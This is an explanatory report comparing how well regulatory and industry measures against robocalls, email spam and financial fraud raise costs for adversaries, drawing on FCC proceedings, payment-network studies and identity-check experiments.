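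The most useful part of the signature may be the signing carrier's name. A fraudulent carrier can inflate the grade, but it can't easily sign in another carrier's name, so the receiving side can learn which signers to distrust. The system's designers intended carriers to build reputations this way. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that tracks illegal calls, has proposed letting mobile customers send calls from suspect signers straight to voicemail. A bad reputation would then hurt a carrier, at least until it acquired a new name.

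Signing may have reduced spoofing. Complaints to the FCC about misleading caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, from 57,075 to 29,180, while Do Not Call complaints fell by only 25%. This fits a shift from spoofed numbers to rented ones, but the evidence is weak because recipients often can't tell whether a number is spoofed.

Carriers that rely on the grades can harm honest callers. Convo, which provides sign-language relay calls for Deaf people, worries that its users' calls could get level C and that carriers might then block them or mark them as spam. The calls would get that grade because the system has less information about these callers than about a shell company with a rented number.

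### The Robocall Mitigation Database

Since 2021, the FCC has also required carriers to file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, stating who they are, whether they sign their calls and how they keep illegal calls off their networks. It gradually extended this requirement to every carrier that handles US calls. Carriers must refuse calls sent directly by any carrier not in the database, so removal effectively cuts a carrier off from the US phone network.

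The threat is serious, but getting into the database has been easy. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a proposal from July, reports over 11,000 filings. One carrier uploaded a tax document instead of its plan against robocalls, and another included the personal details of someone unconnected to the company. Some carriers upload their plans in a format that software can't search, which the FCC suspects is sometimes deliberate. The FCC would also like tools that flag plans copied from unrelated carriers, though it gives no figure for how common copying is.

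The FCC also suspects that some entries are "dummy filings", which belong to no functioning carrier. When the FCC removes a firm that carries illegal calls, the firm could switch to the name on a dummy filing and resume within days. The FCC is still investigating how often this happens, but it has seen carriers come back under new names without a dummy filing. For example, it found that One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two firms that had already received cease-and-desist letters.

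A carrier that the FCC removes can return cheaply under a new name. The FCC has adopted an annual fee of $100, which had not yet taken effect in July 2026. For a carrier that passes on a million calls before it is removed, the fee would come to a hundredth of a cent per call. The standard starting point for a fine for false information in a filing is $10,000, but a carrier that can disappear and return under a new name has little reason to fear it.

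The FCC rarely removed carriers from the database until it began checking filings in bulk. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 carriers to fix their entries or explain why they should stay. It removed 185 carriers on 6 August 2025 and another 1,203 on 25 August because their filings lacked required information. Removals since January 2025 had passed 1,400 by July 2026, so these two rounds account for more than nine in ten of them.

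On 2 September 2026, the FCC (2026) removed 14 more carriers and gave the remaining carriers two days to start blocking calls from them. The FCC said the 14 had not corrected deficient filings after being ordered to do so. It did not accuse them of carrying fraudulent calls.

An official can see within minutes that a carrier's plan is missing, but proving that the carrier knowingly helped a fraud ring can take months. A carrier that ignores repeated orders may well be a shell, and removing it also takes away an identity that someone could have used later. But some of the removed carriers were probably just small and disorganized. By March 2026 the FCC had provisionally readmitted 35 carriers on condition that they fix their filings. A fraud ring that had a capable employee or an AI system write its plan would have passed the check.

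A few removals did concern conduct. In 2025 the FCC removed 12 companies for failing to answer requests to trace suspicious calls, and in June 2026 it removed SK Teleco for responding inadequately to 16 such requests. These removals penalize the right people, though slowly. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, the carriers that took SK Teleco's traffic had repeatedly learned of its scam calls through traces and kept accepting them.

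There is no good estimate of how many illegal calls the removals prevented. In its July proposal, the FCC asks how to measure the effect of better database rules and separate it from the effects of its other measures. The removals also affect honest customers of the removed carriers. Other carriers must still connect these customers' emergency calls, but will refuse their other calls until the customers switch carriers. The FCC has proposed requiring removed carriers to warn their customers.

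### Fines and blocking orders

The authorities have to find a robocaller before they can punish it. The Industry Traceback Group, which the phone companies run, starts with the carrier whose customer received a suspicious call. That carrier names the one that handed it the call, which names the one before it, and so on back to the source. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each carrier. Since January 2024, carriers have had to answer the group's requests within 24 hours. The group began more than 3,600 traces that year, which is few compared with the billions of robocalls, but a single trace can expose a campaign of millions of calls.

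A robocaller that is caught and fined may still not pay. In August 2023 the FCC fined the Cox/Jones network $299,997,000, its largest robocall fine at the time. That is about six cents for each of five billion calls, at least sixty times what a six-second call costs today. If the network had expected to pay, the calls would almost certainly not have been worth making. But it never responded when the FCC proposed the fine. The FCC can't enforce payment itself, so it referred the case to the Department of Justice in September 2023.

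The FCC lists ten such referrals to the Department of Justice for robocall and related violations between 2018 and 2024. In 2024, neither agency collected any fines or penalties for these violations. That is only one year, and the department may still recover some of the money. Even so, an operator in 2024 had little reason to count the announced fines among its expected costs. Many of these defendants probably have no assets the government could collect.

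An order to carriers works without the caller's cooperation or money. The FCC normally starts by sending a carrier a notice to investigate particular traffic. If the carrier ignores it or lets similar calls through, the FCC issues a first order with a last chance to comply, and then a final order that requires the carriers that receive calls directly from the offender to stop accepting them. This can be slow. Veriwave Telco didn't reply to an April 2024 notice about robocalls for a dubious "tax relief" program, and the FCC didn't issue the first order until July.

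The FCC moved faster against the Cox and Jones network. In July 2022, while the calls were still going out, it told all US carriers to stop carrying traffic from certain members. By the FCC's count, the network's warranty calls then fell by 99%.

The order may not have caused the whole decline in calls. In the same month, Ohio's attorney general, in coordination with the FCC, sued several members of the robocall network. The lawsuit could have scared them into stopping or made their partners drop them. Because the two measures came together and there was no comparison group, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But Cox and Jones had been sued before and had kept calling despite lifetime bans. It therefore seems more likely that losing access to the phone network caused most of the decline, with the Ohio lawsuit perhaps contributing.

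By a lower estimate, auto-warranty calls from all sources fell by about 80%. Both figures can be right, because the FCC's figure is for one network, while the lower one would include calls from rival warranty sellers and from any of the network's customers who found another way to place calls. The lower figure is the relevant one for people who want the calls to stop, and it is still a large drop.

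The total number of robocalls changed much less. A widely quoted estimate from YouMail, a company with a call-blocking app, stayed between 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. The FCC's count of five billion Cox/Jones calls in three months is a rate of 20 billion a year. If the two counts were comparable, removing those calls should have cut the national total by more than a third. It didn't, so either the counts differ a great deal or other robocalls replaced the missing ones.

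The replacement calls may have been less harmful. YouMail's total includes reminders and other lawful robocalls, and a rise in those could hide a fall in fraud. Victims' losses would show whether fraud fell, but the available figures don't isolate the effect of the order. Americans reported losing $948 million to fraud by phone call in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission data that the FCC cites. On this evidence, the order badly damaged one large commercial adversary but did not noticeably shrink the robocall business overall.

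### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The political consultant Steve Kramer had paid someone $150 to make the message. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known New Hampshire political operative who had no connection to Kramer.

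The calls entered the phone network through Lingo Telecom, which signed 3,978 of them at level A, the best grade. This was wrong, since the number belonged to someone else. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used, and hadn't checked. Beating the system took little skill, because Kramer didn't have to forge a signature or break into anything.

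AI made the message cheap and convincing but did not change how the call reached voters. The $150 comes to less than four cents for each call that Lingo signed. Kramer still needed a phone number to display and a carrier willing to take the calls, and a proper check when the carrier took them would have worked equally well against an AI voice and a human impressionist. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that the existing restrictions on "artificial" voices cover AI-generated ones, so callers need the recipient's consent to use them.

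Kramer, the caller, and Lingo, the carrier, responded differently to enforcement. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 and referred the fine for collection in December, which means he had not paid. Within about two weeks of the calls, Lingo received a notice warning that other carriers might have to stop taking its traffic. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine in May, and by August Lingo had agreed to settle. Lingo had a business to protect and could lose far more from being cut off than it could earn from a few thousand short calls. This gave the FCC leverage over Lingo that it lacked over Kramer.

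Both penalties came too late to help the voters, because the calls were over before anyone could act. A blocking order, which worked well against a campaign lasting years, would have been useless here for the same reason. To stop an adversary who needs only one evening, the checks have to come before the first call.

### Vetting the carriers

Illegal calls appear to pass through few companies. David Frankel, the chief executive of ZipDX, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company had analyzed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, so 25 is fewer than one in 400. Frankel's sample may not represent all illegal calls, but TransNexus' ten prolific signers also suggest that the calls are concentrated among few companies.

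If those 25 carriers were hard to replace, cutting them off would eliminate most of the problem with little effect on anyone else. But fraudsters may have gathered there because these carriers check their customers least, in which case the calls would move to the next most tolerant carrier. The steady national total after the Cox/Jones order suggests that many of the lost calls were replaced, and hundreds of new carriers appear every year. If calls do move this way, cutting off the worst carriers would have to be combined with making new ones more expensive to set up.

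Carriers already have a general duty to know the "upstream" carriers that hand them calls, and the FCC's proposal of May 2026 would spell out what this means. Before accepting traffic, a carrier would have to collect the upstream carrier's ownership details, financial information and copies of its leaders' identity documents. It would also have to confirm that the address is a real place of business, talk to at least one of the people in charge and look for signs that the company is a banned one under a new name. Afterwards, it would have to monitor the calls and end the service if the upstream carrier was probably sending illegal ones.

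The FCC argues that this would raise both the cost of looking legitimate and the chance of being caught later. It prefers to concentrate on carriers because vetting every customer thoroughly would be a far bigger job. There are some 11,000 carriers, each of which takes calls directly from only a few others, while the United States has about 471 million retail phone connections.

Some of the proposed checks would be easy for an adversary to pass. The FCC wants carriers to watch for websites with many spelling mistakes, fake customer reviews and photos of staff who don't exist. An AI system can write a clean website in minutes, and a hired stand-in could handle the conversation with the carrier. Verified ownership and a real office are harder to produce repeatedly, so requiring them should do more to slow a ring that needs a new carrier every few weeks.

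The proposed penalties are large compared with what a carrier earns. A carrier that failed to vet an upstream company would face a base fine of $2,500 per illegal call, and one that gave a false grade would face $1,000 per call. If a six-second call brings in less than a tenth of a cent, a single $2,500 fine would wipe out the revenue from 2.5 million calls. At $1,000 per call, the base fine for Lingo's 3,978 calls would have been nearly $4 million, about twice what the FCC proposed in 2024. The fines would only work on carriers that can be made to pay, but the companies that currently take traffic from shady carriers include established businesses.

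The proposal would also close the gaps where calls lose their signatures. Most carriers would have to block unsigned non-emergency calls that reach them over internet protocol, and nobody could deliberately choose an old link when a modern one was available. The FCC worries that bad carriers might respond by using only old links, which would move the same calls to a different route.

Several groups had already objected to parts of this approach in related proceedings. Numeracle doubts that carriers can be trusted to vet anyone as long as they earn money from the calls. The National Consumer Law Center prefers strong rules that make every carrier on a call's route know its traffic and block calls of unknown legality. INCOMPAS, a trade association for smaller telecom competitors, argued in 2023 that many resellers might struggle to get the company number they need to sign calls. This matters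 because the FCC now wants resellers to take more responsibility for the grades. The FCC also asks whether big carriers might use the vetting rules as an excuse to turn away competitors. It proposes to require that refusals be "objectively reasonable", but also to protect carriers from liability for reasonable refusals, so a small company wrongly refused might have trouble getting compensation.

The FCC's cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle these objections. The FCC expects minimal costs for carriers that already take their duties seriously and considers the costs for everyone else justified. It also expects any revenue lost with the illegal calls to return once people trust their phones again. These guesses are plausible, but the FCC hasn't estimated how many illegal calls the rules would prevent and asks the public how to do so. The rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication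 of a final version, so they could not bind carriers before the second half of 2027.

In July 2026 the FCC also raised the idea of requiring carriers to obtain a letter of credit before they can enter the database. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a set amount if the carrier doesn't. The FCC sees four advantages. The bank would investigate the applicant before making the promise, and this might deter some bad carriers from applying. The FCC could use the letter to collect fines that a court had ordered a carrier to pay. A carrier that the FCC had removed would also need a new letter each time it came back under a new name.

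The last advantage matters most for raising adversary costs, because the expense would recur. A shell company with no credit history would probably have to deposit the full amount with the bank, and would have to persuade another bank after every removal. Unlike the $100 fee, this should cost dishonest carriers more than honest ones.

How much the deposit would deter carriers from passing on illegal calls depends on details that the FCC has left open, including the amount. The FCC expects to draw on the letter of credit to collect fines that a court has ordered, and asks whether other uses would be allowed. If a court order is always necessary, the owner of a shell company that is removed from the database could get the deposit back and use the same money to open another, losing only some time and a bank fee. The deposit would be a much greater deterrent if the FCC could take it soon after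 proving that the carrier had passed on illegal calls, though honest carriers would then need a quick way to appeal.

Among honest companies, small and new carriers would bear most of the cost, because banks already trust the big ones. To limit this, the FCC asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years, or to apply the rule only to foreign carriers or first-time applicants. A three-year exemption would spare many honest firms, but it would also make old database entries more valuable to fraudsters, because anyone who had kept a dummy filing since 2023 could claim the exemption unless the FCC demanded proof that the company had been carrying calls.

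## Which measures against email spam hurt spammers?

Spammers send bulk email to people who didn't ask for it, usually to sell them something or defraud them. Since 2003 they have faced a US law on honest advertising, occasional prison sentences, campaigns to close the bank accounts of the shops they advertise, and Gmail and Yahoo rules that require senders to prove which domain an email comes from. The campaigns against bank accounts did the clearest damage. They badly hurt sellers of counterfeit software, although most online pharmacies found other banks.

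### The CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, lets companies email advertisements to people who never asked for them, on certain conditions, which the Federal Trade Commission explains in a guide for businesses. The sender's details and the subject line must be accurate, and the message must make clear that it is an advertisement and give a postal address. Recipients must be able to unsubscribe for free, and the sender then has ten business days to stop. Each email that breaks the rules can lead to a penalty of up to $53,088.

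Big retailers mostly obeyed anti-spam laws. In a 2005 test, FTC staff used three email accounts to sign up for promotions from online shops, then unsubscribed six weeks later. 89% of the shops honoured all three requests. The non-profit Online Trust Alliance later found that 10% of the top 200 online retailers were violating US and Canadian anti-spam laws.

Spammers mostly ignored the CAN-SPAM Act. Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, cites a study that checked unsolicited advertisements for a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working way to unsubscribe. Six months after the Act took effect, 14.3% met all three requirements, and two years later only 5.7% did. The filtering company MX Logic sampled 10,000 spam messages each week. The share that complied ranged from 0.54% in July 2004 to 7% that December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*, and never reached 1% in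 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

Obeying the Act would have hurt a spammer's business much more than it hurt a retailer's. Filters can easily catch a message labelled as an advertisement, and a spammer who honours every unsubscribe request soon runs short of addresses. A retailer loses little by dropping people who don't want its offers. Compliance could therefore have signalled honesty, but the Act didn't require email providers to refuse messages that lacked an address or an unsubscribe link.

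Kigerl tested whether the Act reduced spam, using 2.07 million messages that bait addresses had collected between 1998 and 2008. The Act made no detectable difference to the monthly volume of spam or to the share that appeared to come from the United States. Internet use was growing quickly, which could have hidden a small effect. The FTC told Congress in December 2005 that spam had begun to fall, but conceded that better filtering may have contributed more than the law (Mark, *FTC*, 2005).

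Prison may have deterred some spammers. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with news reports of enforcement. Months with more ongoing trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam. More days in detention were also associated with less spam, but fines made no difference, perhaps because many spammers earned enough to pay them. But more news reports of detentions were associated with more spam, which Kigerl suggests was because very short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

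These are only correlations. For example, spam might fall after an arrest because the police seized the spammer's computers, even if the arrest deterred nobody else. Prosecutions were also rare, and Kigerl describes the Act as largely unenforced.

The security camera company Verkada received the largest penalty in the history of the CAN-SPAM Act, $2.95 million in August 2024, according to the security firm Adaptive Security. Verkada was easy to find and could pay, unlike many of the people who send spam from hijacked computers.

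### One buyer in 12.5 million messages

Spammers can make money from very few customers. In 2008 the computer scientist Chris Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale by taking over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in the messages to lead to an imitation pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no payment. Over 26 days, about 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, averaging just under $100. That is one attempted purchase per 12.5 million messages, a figure Kigerl also cites.

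At that rate, a million messages bring in about $8 in sales. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a typical pharmacy spammer received a 40% commission, which would be about $3.20. A spammer with a better mailing list might earn much more. But in a campaign like this one, a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have wiped out the profit. A hospital could easily afford $10 to send a million appointment reminders.

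Charging money for email would have required a worldwide billing system, and owners of hijacked computers might have received the bills. Some researchers instead proposed "proof of work", in which the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle before the recipient's email service accepts a message. Someone who sends twenty emails a day would hardly notice a few seconds of computing for each, while a spammer would need many computers to send millions.

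*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports that spammers can buy a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10. Suppose a spammer pays one cent for such a computer and can use it for 30 days. With a commission of $3.20 per million messages, the spammer earns the cent back after 3,125 messages. To prevent the spammer from sending that many in 30 days, each puzzle would have to take about 14 minutes. A company that wanted to email a newsletter to 10,000 customers would then need 96 days of computing on a similar machine.

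Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton reached the same conclusion in 2004 with a much more careful calculation. They worked out how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to restrain spammers who used hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. They then checked records from a large internet provider and found that puzzles this hard would have prevented many honest senders from sending their usual amount of email. Exempting honest bulk senders might solve this, but email services would first need a way to recognize them.

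### Why banks were harder to replace than websites

By 2010, most spammers who advertised goods worked on commission for "affiliate programmes", which supplied the website, took the payments and arranged delivery. Levchenko and colleagues traced one sale that began in October 2010, when a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a package arrived from India.

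To find out which of these links mattered most, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They focused on drugs and herbal products, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and identified 45 affiliate programmes that used about 69,000 domains. They then tried to buy from the shops with prepaid Visa cards, whose issuer could tell them which bank was collecting the money. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorized and 56 led to a completed payment. All but seven of the paid orders arrived.

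The 76 authorized purchases went through only 13 banks. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This figure is a share of spam, not sales, and rests on the assumption that shops in the same programme used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But if NauNet had cancelled them all, the sellers could have bought new ones elsewhere the same day. The two payment studies give these figures for what a seller would need to replace.

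| Resource | Alternatives | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 in bulk, within minutes |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | From about $30 a month, or a few cents for a hijacked computer |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to serve such sellers | At least five days and often weeks, plus any money the old bank keeps |

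A bank that collects card payments for a shop has to cover the refunds if customers dispute their payments after the shop has disappeared. Visa and Mastercard can also fine the bank or expel it from their networks. Banks therefore investigate applicants and commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. The seller may lose this money if the bank closes its account over a complaint. This reserve works much like the deposit that a letter of credit might require from phone carriers, except that it grows with the seller's revenue.

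In the four months after the main study, Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders. Many programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the researchers. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to banks that served spam-advertised shops. A few test purchases could keep the list of banks up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts. But the blacklist could also block payments to lawful shops at the same banks.

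### What complaints to card networks did

McCoy and colleagues observed a similar idea in practice. In the spring and summer of 2011, few people were targeting the sellers' accounts, but that November a major software company began systematically buying counterfeit copies of its products online and complaining to the card network. The network then identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines unless it acted. Drug companies also complained, but less comprehensively.

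The researchers followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes over two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In nearly all the cases they examined, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to orders placed after an account had disappeared.

| Later orders | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
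|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Succeeded through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks. But among drug sellers, the main result was a move to another bank, and the share with no later successful order was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. Complaints were associated with closures only among software sellers, and the 38% represents just six accounts. The table also leaves out accounts that stayed open, so it can't show how many more stayed open when nobody complained.

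Moving to a new bank was still expensive. The seller lost sales in the meantime and probably lost the money the old bank was holding, an amount that in many cases could exceed $1 million. The complaint required a purchase costing a few tens of dollars, and few other measures impose such a large cost for so little money.

Messages from the sellers suggest that the software campaign worked. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. At least two counterfeit software programmes kept their banks, although someone on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all of them had closed. The campaign still did far more damage than scattered complaints could have. The software company pursued every programme and every new account, so even a bank that specialized in risky customers had little reason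 to accept these programmes.

The drug market was larger, more profitable and more sophisticated. In March 2012 one pharmacy spammer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but most of the pharmacies were still in business. Neither payment study measured whether the complaints reduced the total volume of spam.

### How the sellers adapted

Some sellers tried to identify the investigators among their customers. Fourteen drug programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and others asked for a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription. The illegal pharmacies' own "know your customer" checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began asking for photo ID, one of its spammers reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes accepted only existing customers, which kept out new investigators but lost them most of their sales.

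Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of its products. Two programmes selling counterfeit software took advantage of this rule by dropping the complaining company's software and continuing to sell everyone else's, and their banks kept serving them. Some pharmacies tried something similar by replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, although customers might not recognize the name.

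Sellers also began to disguise what they were selling. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 almost 90% of the drug payments had the correct code. In June 2011, Visa classified online drug sales as high risk and tightened its rules for banks that accept such sellers. By mid-2012, nearly 70% of the payments had a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These arrangements were fragile because a bank that discovered one could close the account without waiting for a complaint from a brand owner.

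Visa's stricter rules also applied to lawful online pharmacies. Card processing can cost a high-risk seller 10% or more of its revenue, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary shop, and the bank may hold back another 10% for months. McCoy and colleagues don't estimate how many lawful pharmacies had to pay more or lost their accounts.

### Where closing bank accounts doesn't work

The method depends on the adversary needing a card payment from a willing customer. In 2012 some counterfeit software sellers tried to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin but failed. Shoppers weren't used to paying that way and could go to a competitor that still took cards.

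A fraud victim may be easier to persuade to buy cryptocurrency and send it to a stranger, because they may believe that they are helping a partner or saving their life savings. The adversary then has no bank that a card network can threaten, and no revenue held back to cover refunds. The exchange where the victim buys the cryptocurrency might still notice something suspicious, but its customer is the victim, so closing the account would do little harm to the adversary.

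Some adversaries don't ask for payment. A spammer who steals passwords can sell them, and a foreign intelligence service may only want to read a target's email. Closing the bank accounts of online shops doesn't affect either of them. It also wouldn't have stopped the fake Biden robocall, which didn't ask voters for money.

### Proving where an email comes from

Email was designed without a reliable way to check who sent a message. Three standards partly fill this gap by letting a receiving service check the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its email. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC links these checks to the address the reader sees. As the Internet Society explains, it also lets the domain's owner ask receiving services to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

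An authenticated email may still be fraudulent, just as a signed phone call may be. A bank can stop outsiders from using its exact domain, but a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain and send authenticated email from it.

For years, honest senders had little reason to adopt email authentication standards. *The Evolution of DNS based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) found that only about 3% of domains used all three. US and UK government domains had higher adoption of at least one standard because of binding legal directives.

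Some spammers adopted SPF early. In its early years, 84% of the email that used SPF was spam, according to Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication*. But spam made up about 80% of all email at the end of 2004, by an estimate that Kigerl cites. If the share was similar when the SPF figure was collected, knowing that a message used SPF barely helped the receiving service judge whether it was spam.

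More recent figures also suggest that authentication is a weak obstacle. In data from before the 2024 rules, Cloudflare, which sells email security, found that 89% of unwanted messages had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks. Some of these would have come from hijacked accounts or free email services rather than from spammers' own domains. About 30% of the threats Cloudflare detected involved newly registered domains, which are cheap to buy and easy to authenticate.

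### The Gmail and Yahoo rules

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%. Kumaran, a Google manager, then announced stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. Google argued that attackers could easily hide among honest bulk senders whose systems were badly configured.

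From February 2024, bulk senders had to use all three standards, let people unsubscribe from advertising with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google first returned temporary errors for a small portion of the messages that broke these rules and planned to start rejecting them gradually in April, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google stepped up enforcement again in November 2025.

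The penalties depend on which requirement a sender fails to meet. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, messages that fail the SPF or DKIM requirements may be rejected or end up in the spam folder. A sender without one-click unsubscribe mainly loses access to help with delivery problems. A sender with a high rate of spam reports also loses that help, and its messages are less likely to reach the inbox.

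The limit on spam reports probably hurts spammers more than the technical requirements do, because they can set up SPF and DKIM correctly but can't easily stop recipients from reporting unwanted messages. They could switch domains after too many reports, but they would have to keep buying new ones. If a $1 domain lasted for 5,000 messages, a million messages would cost an extra $200. A campaign that earned $8 per million messages would then lose money, but one that stole thousands of dollars from a single victim could still profit.

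### What the 65% fall means

In 2024 Google reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and that senders had sent 265 billion fewer of them that year. Valimail, which sells authentication services, repeats these figures approvingly in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

Google's figures show a fall in unauthenticated email, but not necessarily in spam. An honest company or a spammer that set up SPF and DKIM would reduce the number of unauthenticated messages without sending fewer emails. Only messages that people stopped sending, or that Gmail newly refused, could represent a reduction in spam, and the figures don't separate these from messages that are still sent but are now authenticated.

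Honest senders probably account for much of the change. In the first sixty days of 2024, Valimail saw 2.5 million domains adopt authentication or a DMARC policy, and Google reported that 50% more bulk senders were following best security practices. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, according to Kumaran, so even if all 265 billion missing messages had been spam, they would equal less than 18 days of blocked email.

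The rules may still help Gmail recognize spam. As more honest senders authenticate their email, a missing signature becomes a stronger sign of spam. Authentication also lets Gmail judge a domain by its past behaviour without counting forged messages against it. A service that turned away AI agents without credentials might gain the same two benefits.

Protection against impersonation is less complete than the adoption figures suggest. Most email marketers who rushed to comply chose the weakest DMARC setting, according to Valimail. With that setting, a sender meets Google's minimum requirement without asking receiving services to reject or quarantine forged messages.

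### What honest senders paid

The threshold of 5,000 messages a day exempts most small businesses from the full requirements. The email delivery company Mailgun says that many low-volume senders had little to change. But in its survey, 36.9% of senders weren't familiar with the new rules, and another 23.8% were only somewhat familiar. Some may have learned of the rules when Gmail began rejecting their messages.

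The survey doesn't show how much money senders spent or how many wanted messages went missing. A company with an IT department can probably set up authentication fairly easily. A small charity might have to pay someone to do it, and a mistake in its list of permitted servers could cause Gmail to reject genuine messages. Google enforced its rules gradually, which gave honest senders some time to find such mistakes.

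The threshold can also catch organizations that rarely send much email. Google counts all messages from the same main domain and permanently classifies a sender as a bulk sender once it reaches the limit. If a charity that normally emails fifty people a week sends one emergency appeal to 5,000 Gmail addresses, it has to follow the bulk rules from then on. A spammer who reaches the limit can abandon the domain and buy another.

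## Do identity checks keep criminals out of banks and phone networks?

Banks must find out who their customers are, and in many countries shops that sell SIM cards must do the same. Similar "know your customer" (KYC) duties apply to US phone carriers, and some people want to extend them to companies that sell AI models and computing power. In banking and phone sales, identity checks at sign-up have mostly failed to keep criminals out, because criminals can find a careless provider or use somebody else's name. The checks work better where the provider has something to lose and keeps monitoring the account.

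### What a bank has to do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a club of powerful countries, sets the international rules, and national laws apply them to banks. Suppose a fraud ring wants an account to receive its victims' payments. The bank has four jobs, and the ring has a way around each:

1. The bank identifies the customer, usually from a passport or other photo ID. The ring can use a forged or stolen document, or pay somebody with a clean record to open the account.
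2. If the customer is a company, the bank finds the "beneficial owner", the person who really controls it. The ring can name a stand-in or use a company that nobody can trace.
3. The bank monitors payments and looks harder at risky customers. The ring can make its payments look like those of an ordinary shop.
4. The bank reports anything suspicious to the authorities. The money may be gone by then, and the report costs the ring nothing until somebody acts on it.

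*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) gives the example of a customer who arrives with a suitcase of cash. This is legal, but the bank should ask where the money came from and tell the authorities. Banks don't always do this. In a 2011 survey by the British regulator, more than half of the banks had failed to carry out the extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks explained that the customers were "very nice" or came "from a respectable family".

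### Shopping for an untraceable company

A shell company has no real business of its own. Most are lawful, but if nobody can trace one to its owner, its bank account is effectively anonymous. International rules therefore require firms that set up companies for clients to collect proof of identity.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so. Around 2010 and 2011, they sent more than 7,000 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality. In each email, they asked what identity documents the firm would need.

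The researchers varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. Some other consultants worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption. Others were citizens of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

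In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and in 22% they did not ask for any identification. The table shows results as shares of all emails sent for the international sample, which included few US firms.

| Email | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 45% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
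| Corruption risk | 54% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Mentioned penalties | 50% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offered to pay extra | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

Even a customer who looked like a terrorist financier would have needed to write to only about 18 firms to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 for the basic inquiry. At less than half a cent per AI-written email, the search would cost under ten cents, while the company itself costs at least a few hundred dollars. A rule that most firms follow adds almost nothing to an adversary's costs when firms that break it are this easy to find.

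Offering a bribe had a mixed effect. When the customer offered to pay extra, firms asked for certified documents less often, but they were also less likely to offer their services without asking for any documents. Mentioning penalties didn't make firms more careful, perhaps because they doubted that anyone would enforce them.

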